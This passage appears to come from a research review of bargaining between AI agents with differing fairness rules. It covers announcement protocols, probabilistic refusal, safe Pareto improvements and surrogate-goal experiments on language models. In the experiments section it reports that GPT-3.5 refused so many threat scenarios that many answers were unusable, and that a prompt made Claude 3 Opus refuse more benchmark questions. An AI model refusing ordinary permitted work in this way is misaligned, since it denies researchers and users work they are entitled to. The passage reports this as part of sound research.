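| **First agent accepts equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The pairing that scored 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the first agent was flexible and to 0.69 when the second was. Part of the remaining loss in the second case may come from the sum rule itself, which scored only 0.82 when both agents followed it. In pairings that already worked, flexibility lowered the score slightly. For example, a first agent that accepted only equality scored 0.92 with a partner that accepted only the sum, while a flexible first agent scored 0.85 with the same partner.

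How an agent draws its next rule also affects the split. Suppose two flexible agents play the repeated concert game, where the sum rule picks Bach, with payoffs of (4, 1), and the equality rule picks Stravinsky, with payoffs of (2, 2). If they notice each mismatch after one round and both then draw again with even odds, they lose one round on average before they settle. They are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, so their payoffs in later rounds average (3, 1.5).

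If player 1 draws the sum rule 90 per cent of the time, the agents still lose one round on average, but they settle on Bach nine times out of ten, and player 1 averages 3.8. If player 2 responds by drawing the equality rule 90 per cent of the time, the two concerts are equally likely again, but the agents now lose an average of 4.6 rounds before they match. Each developer therefore gains by making its agent slightly less flexible than the other agent, but both developers do worse if they both do this.

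### The announcement protocol

Agents that can communicate can agree on a shared rule before play instead of finding one by trial and error. In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a simple protocol for this. Each developer trains a policy for each welfare function it accepts, plus a default policy. Before play, the agents announce which welfare functions they accept. If their lists overlap, the protocol picks a function at random from the overlap and both agents follow it. Otherwise, each agent uses its default policy.

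In the concert game, player 1 defaults to the sum rule and player 2 to the equality rule, so they go to different concerts unless there is a rule they both accept.

| | Player 2 announces the sum | Player 2 announces equality | Player 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 announces equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

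Two agents that announce both rules average (3, 1.5). But player 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by announcing only the sum, and player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by announcing only equality. If both do this, they get nothing. (The draft's text gives this outcome as 1.0 and 0.3, but its payoff table has zeros.)

The protocol therefore turns the concert game into a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to be the only stubborn one. Given these payoffs, either player benefits from being stubborn if it thinks the other has less than a one-third chance of being stubborn. If both are stubborn one third of the time, neither can gain by changing, and their average payoffs are (2.67, 1.33).

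This problem does not arise in pure coordination. An agent that announces both options, A and B, gets the full payoff whatever its partner announces, while an agent that announces only A gets nothing if its partner announces only B. Flexibility has no downside here, so a developer has no reason to make an agent less flexible.

The protocol's random choice between two efficient outcomes can also be inefficient. If a third concert had payoffs of (3.5, 1.8), both players would prefer it to a coin toss between (4, 1) and (2, 2). The players may also disagree about the odds, which Stastny and colleagues point out is another bargaining problem. Player 1, for example, would like the protocol to pick the sum rule more than half the time.

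Human negotiators could also exploit an agent that accepts many fairness rules. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades even though nothing rewarded them for doing so. The study suggests that they may have treated their counterparts as people who value fairness, and warns that they may bargain harder once they recognise a language model that tends to concede.

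### Why an unexploitable agent can be only so robust

Stastny and colleagues argue in an appendix that the conflict between flexibility and safety follows from the definition of an equilibrium, so a better protocol would not remove it.

Suppose the players are in equilibrium when both follow the sum rule, and also when both follow the equality rule. Now suppose player 1 follows the sum rule and player 2 follows the equality rule. Player 2 would get 1 if both followed the sum rule, and it can't gain by switching from that to the equality rule, so it gets at most 1. By the same reasoning, player 1 gets at most 2, its payoff when both follow the equality rule.

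The pair can therefore average at most (2, 1), which they could get by spending a third of their evenings at Bach, a third at Stravinsky and a third apart. That is much better than nothing, but both players would prefer the (3, 1.5) that two flexible agents get.

An agent can exceed this limit only by giving its partner a reason to be stubborn. If player 1 accepts Stravinsky when its partner insists, the partner gets 2 by insisting. A partner that would otherwise accept 1 at Bach now does better by refusing, so player 1 can no longer secure its payoff of 4.

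The paper claims that neither player can get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two rules, which is stronger than its assumptions allow. Equilibrium alone implies only that each player gets at most what its partner's rule would give it. The two limits are the same when each player follows the rule it prefers, as in the example. If player 1 follows the equality rule and player 2 follows the sum rule, the equilibrium limits are 4 and 2, which is more than the players can get in the game.

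The argument also doesn't show that stubborn agents will get close to the limit. The amTFT agents with different rules averaged (0, 0), and a pair would need some way to coordinate to reach (2, 1). And the argument doesn't measure how much exploitability an agent must accept for a given gain in robustness.

Whether the agent has been exploited depends on the fairness rule used to judge the outcome. Player 1 gets 2 at Stravinsky instead of 4 at Bach, but 2 is its fair share under the equality rule. A principal who considers both rules reasonable may not mind this much. Conceding to a demand of 7 in the symmetric demand game is different, because an impartial rule can give one player 7 and the other 3 every time only if it treats that split as tied with the reverse split.

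### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

An agent can accept a partner's fairness rule without giving the partner an incentive to insist on it. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the partner also gets less than it would have under the fair deal.

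His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with four rounds, in which two players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One player considers 12 each fair. The other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11. If the first player accepts 11 for itself and 13 for its partner, it rewards the partner for having a skewed idea of fairness. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because the partner then gets less than the 12 it would get from an equal split. Both still do better than the 8 they would get without cooperating.

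Yudkowsky suggested that each player prepare a list of deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for both players, and the player's own share falls faster than its partner's, for example (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The players then look for a deal that both lists allow. *Cooperative Oracles*, a follow-up post from 2017, formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

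One reader proposed a shortcut in which each player gets what the other player's rule would give it. In the concert game this leads to (2, 1), the same point as the limit for stubborn agents. Neither player can raise its own payoff by skewing its rule, since the rule affects only what the partner gets. Other readers objected that a player could therefore cut its partner's payoff without lowering its own, and might do so out of spite, by mistake or as a threat. A small penalty for each step away from the fair deal would give it a reason not to.

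### Refusing with a set probability

In the demand game with a pie of 10, no deal lies between an equal split and a split of 7 and 3. An agent can create an intermediate deal by refusing some of the time. Samin (2024) describes this rule in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. The rule comes from *planecrash*, an online novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote.

Suppose 5 is fair and the partner insists on 7. If the agent concedes with probability 0.7 and otherwise demands 5, the partner averages 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it would get by asking for a fair share. The agent averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, compared with nothing if it always refused.

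In general, the agent should concede to a demand of x with a probability just below 5/x. The table assumes continuous demands and shows the values at exactly 5/x, where the partner averages 5 and is indifferent.

| Partner's demand | Highest safe chance of conceding | Agent's average payoff | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 83% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| **7** | 71% | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| **8** | 63% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
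| **9** | 56% | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A slightly unfair demand therefore leads to only a small loss, which is useful if the partner has made an honest mistake about what is fair. Harsher rules would also remove the incentive to make unfair demands. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, which is 30 per cent when the partner demands 7, but the partner then averages 2.1 and the agent only 0.9.

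### What the refusal rule requires

To apply the rule directly, an agent has to see its partner's demand before it answers, which it can't do in a single round of the demand game. It could still demand 3 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3, whatever the partner does. A partner that demanded 7 would again average 4.9, and one that demanded 5 would get 5. But the agent would make the same low demands of fair partners and average only 3.6 with them instead of 5.

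Repeated play solves this problem. The agent can demand 5 until its partner demands 7, then concede with 70 per cent probability in each round that follows a demand of 7. The partner still does best by demanding 5.

The refusals must also be credible. Training against partners with fixed demands would teach the agent to stop refusing, because refusing such a partner never gains the agent anything. The developer has to set the probability of refusal by hand or train the agent with partners that change their demands in response to refusals.

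Freezing the policy commits the agent to it, but the partner still has to know what the policy is. An agent that conceded 75 per cent of the time instead of 70 would make a demand of 7 worth 5.25 on average. A partner that can't inspect the policy would need roughly 500 rounds to tell these two agents apart reliably.

The partner must also be unable to try again after a refusal. Readers of Samin's post pointed out that a partner could first demand 9 and, if the agent refuses, offer an equal split. If the agent accepts the first demand half the time, the partner averages 7 and the agent 3. Samin proposes that the agent reject every early offer, explain its rule, and apply the rule only to a final offer. But sometimes a partner has a legitimate reason to improve its offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and the agent may be unable to tell this from a tactic.

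Markets create the same problem, because a refused buyer can go to another seller. If every seller's agent concedes to a demand for 7 70 per cent of the time, a buyer that can try two sellers succeeds 91 per cent of the time and averages 6.37. In a clarification to his post, Yudkowsky warned that an agent must account for its partner's other opportunities when deciding how much to concede.

The most serious objection is that the partner can make commitments too. If the partner commits to 7 before it learns about the agent's rule, the rule can't influence that commitment. Samin expects capable agents not to make such commitments, because they would foresee a lower payoff. Some readers replied that each side has the same reason to ignore the other's commitments, since it wants the other to adapt. They also noted that nobody had a formal theory from which Samin's predictions follow. DiGiovanni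 (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how this could go wrong if two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same.

The rule lowers both players' payoffs when they honestly disagree about what is fair. In the concert game, suppose player 1 considers (4, 1) fair and player 2 considers (2, 2) fair. To keep its partner's average below the fair share, player 1 can go to Stravinsky just under half the time, and player 2 can go to Bach just under half the time. If they randomise separately, they miss each other in about half of the rounds and average about (1.5, 0.75), which is no better than if each tossed a coin.

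### Making breakdowns cheaper

An agent that resists exploitation must sometimes refuse an offer, so developers can also try to make refusals less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair division.

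Their own method is for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would clash, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both than the clash and play that instead. For example, suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. One slot is worth (3, 1) to the two principals, another (1, 3), and a third (1, 1). If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, both principals get nothing, so the assistants fall back on the third slot.

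The programs still have to agree on a fallback, and they could disagree about that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program's code, and the programs choose one that is in both sets. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player loses nothing by including a fallback that gives each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get from any efficient outcome.

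In the concert game, those worst payoffs are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, so renegotiation would raise the payoffs of two stubborn agents from (0, 0) to at least (2, 1). In the demand game, the smallest share in any efficient split is 3, so two agents that both demanded 7 would get at least 3 each. The equilibrium argument guarantees no more than these payoffs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can get stuck at them.

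A guaranteed fallback can make agents greedier. Suppose any clash in the demand game now pays 3 to each player.

| | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent demands 5** | 5 | 5 | 3 (was 0) |
| **Agent demands 7** | 7 | 3 (was 0) | 3 (was 0) |

With the fallback, demanding 3 is never better than demanding more, so an agent that learns in this game has no reason to concede. Demanding 7 also becomes more tempting, because it beats demanding 5 whenever partners that demand 3 are more common than partners that demand 5. Without the fallback, they would have to be more than two and a half times as common.

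For this reason, DiGiovanni expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't encourage their partners to demand more. One condition he considers is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused to take part. A developer could meet this condition by training the agent in the original game, where both agents get nothing if their demands clash, and adding the fallback only after freezing the policy. The partner would need some way to check that the developer had done this.

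The proof also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time and can read each other's programs exactly, which is far from how neural networks bargain today. It further assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni writes that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which "invites exploitation". In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and find that even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

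Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident, for example by letting a model make a crude commitment too early. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines tests of whether models endorse such commitments.

### Surrogate goals

In the demand game, the worst a partner can do is refuse to agree, but real negotiators can also threaten harm. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will aim their threats at something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post.

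*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

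A surrogate goal doesn't protect the principal's share, since the agent gives in as often as before. It also works only if Alice believes the agent has the goal. If the agent cares equally about both kinds of threat, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind.

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiments on whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. They usually sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary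 one.

They compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, and the second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In the third, a three-step method, the model decided whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat, translated any such threat into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translated version without seeing the original. The fourth used the same three steps but added fine-tuning for the translation step.

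The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model that had learned the goal too broadly might waste effort on saving banknotes. The shifts in the table are approximate changes in the probability that the model acts to save the money.

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Shift when there was no threat |
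|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1 to 5 points |
| **Prompt, with reasoning** | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| **Prompt, without reasoning** | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. It also had little or no effect on scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas the prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much lower, mostly because the model refused more questions. But the three-step method requires the model to translate threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

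In early trials, before the models had a surrogate goal, strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so the researchers added instructions to prevent this. The experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, so current models may behave differently.

The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing, and the threats came from a fixed text rather than a second agent that chose which threat to make. The experiments therefore show that a model can treat the two threats alike, but they don't show that a real opponent would believe this and switch to the harmless one.
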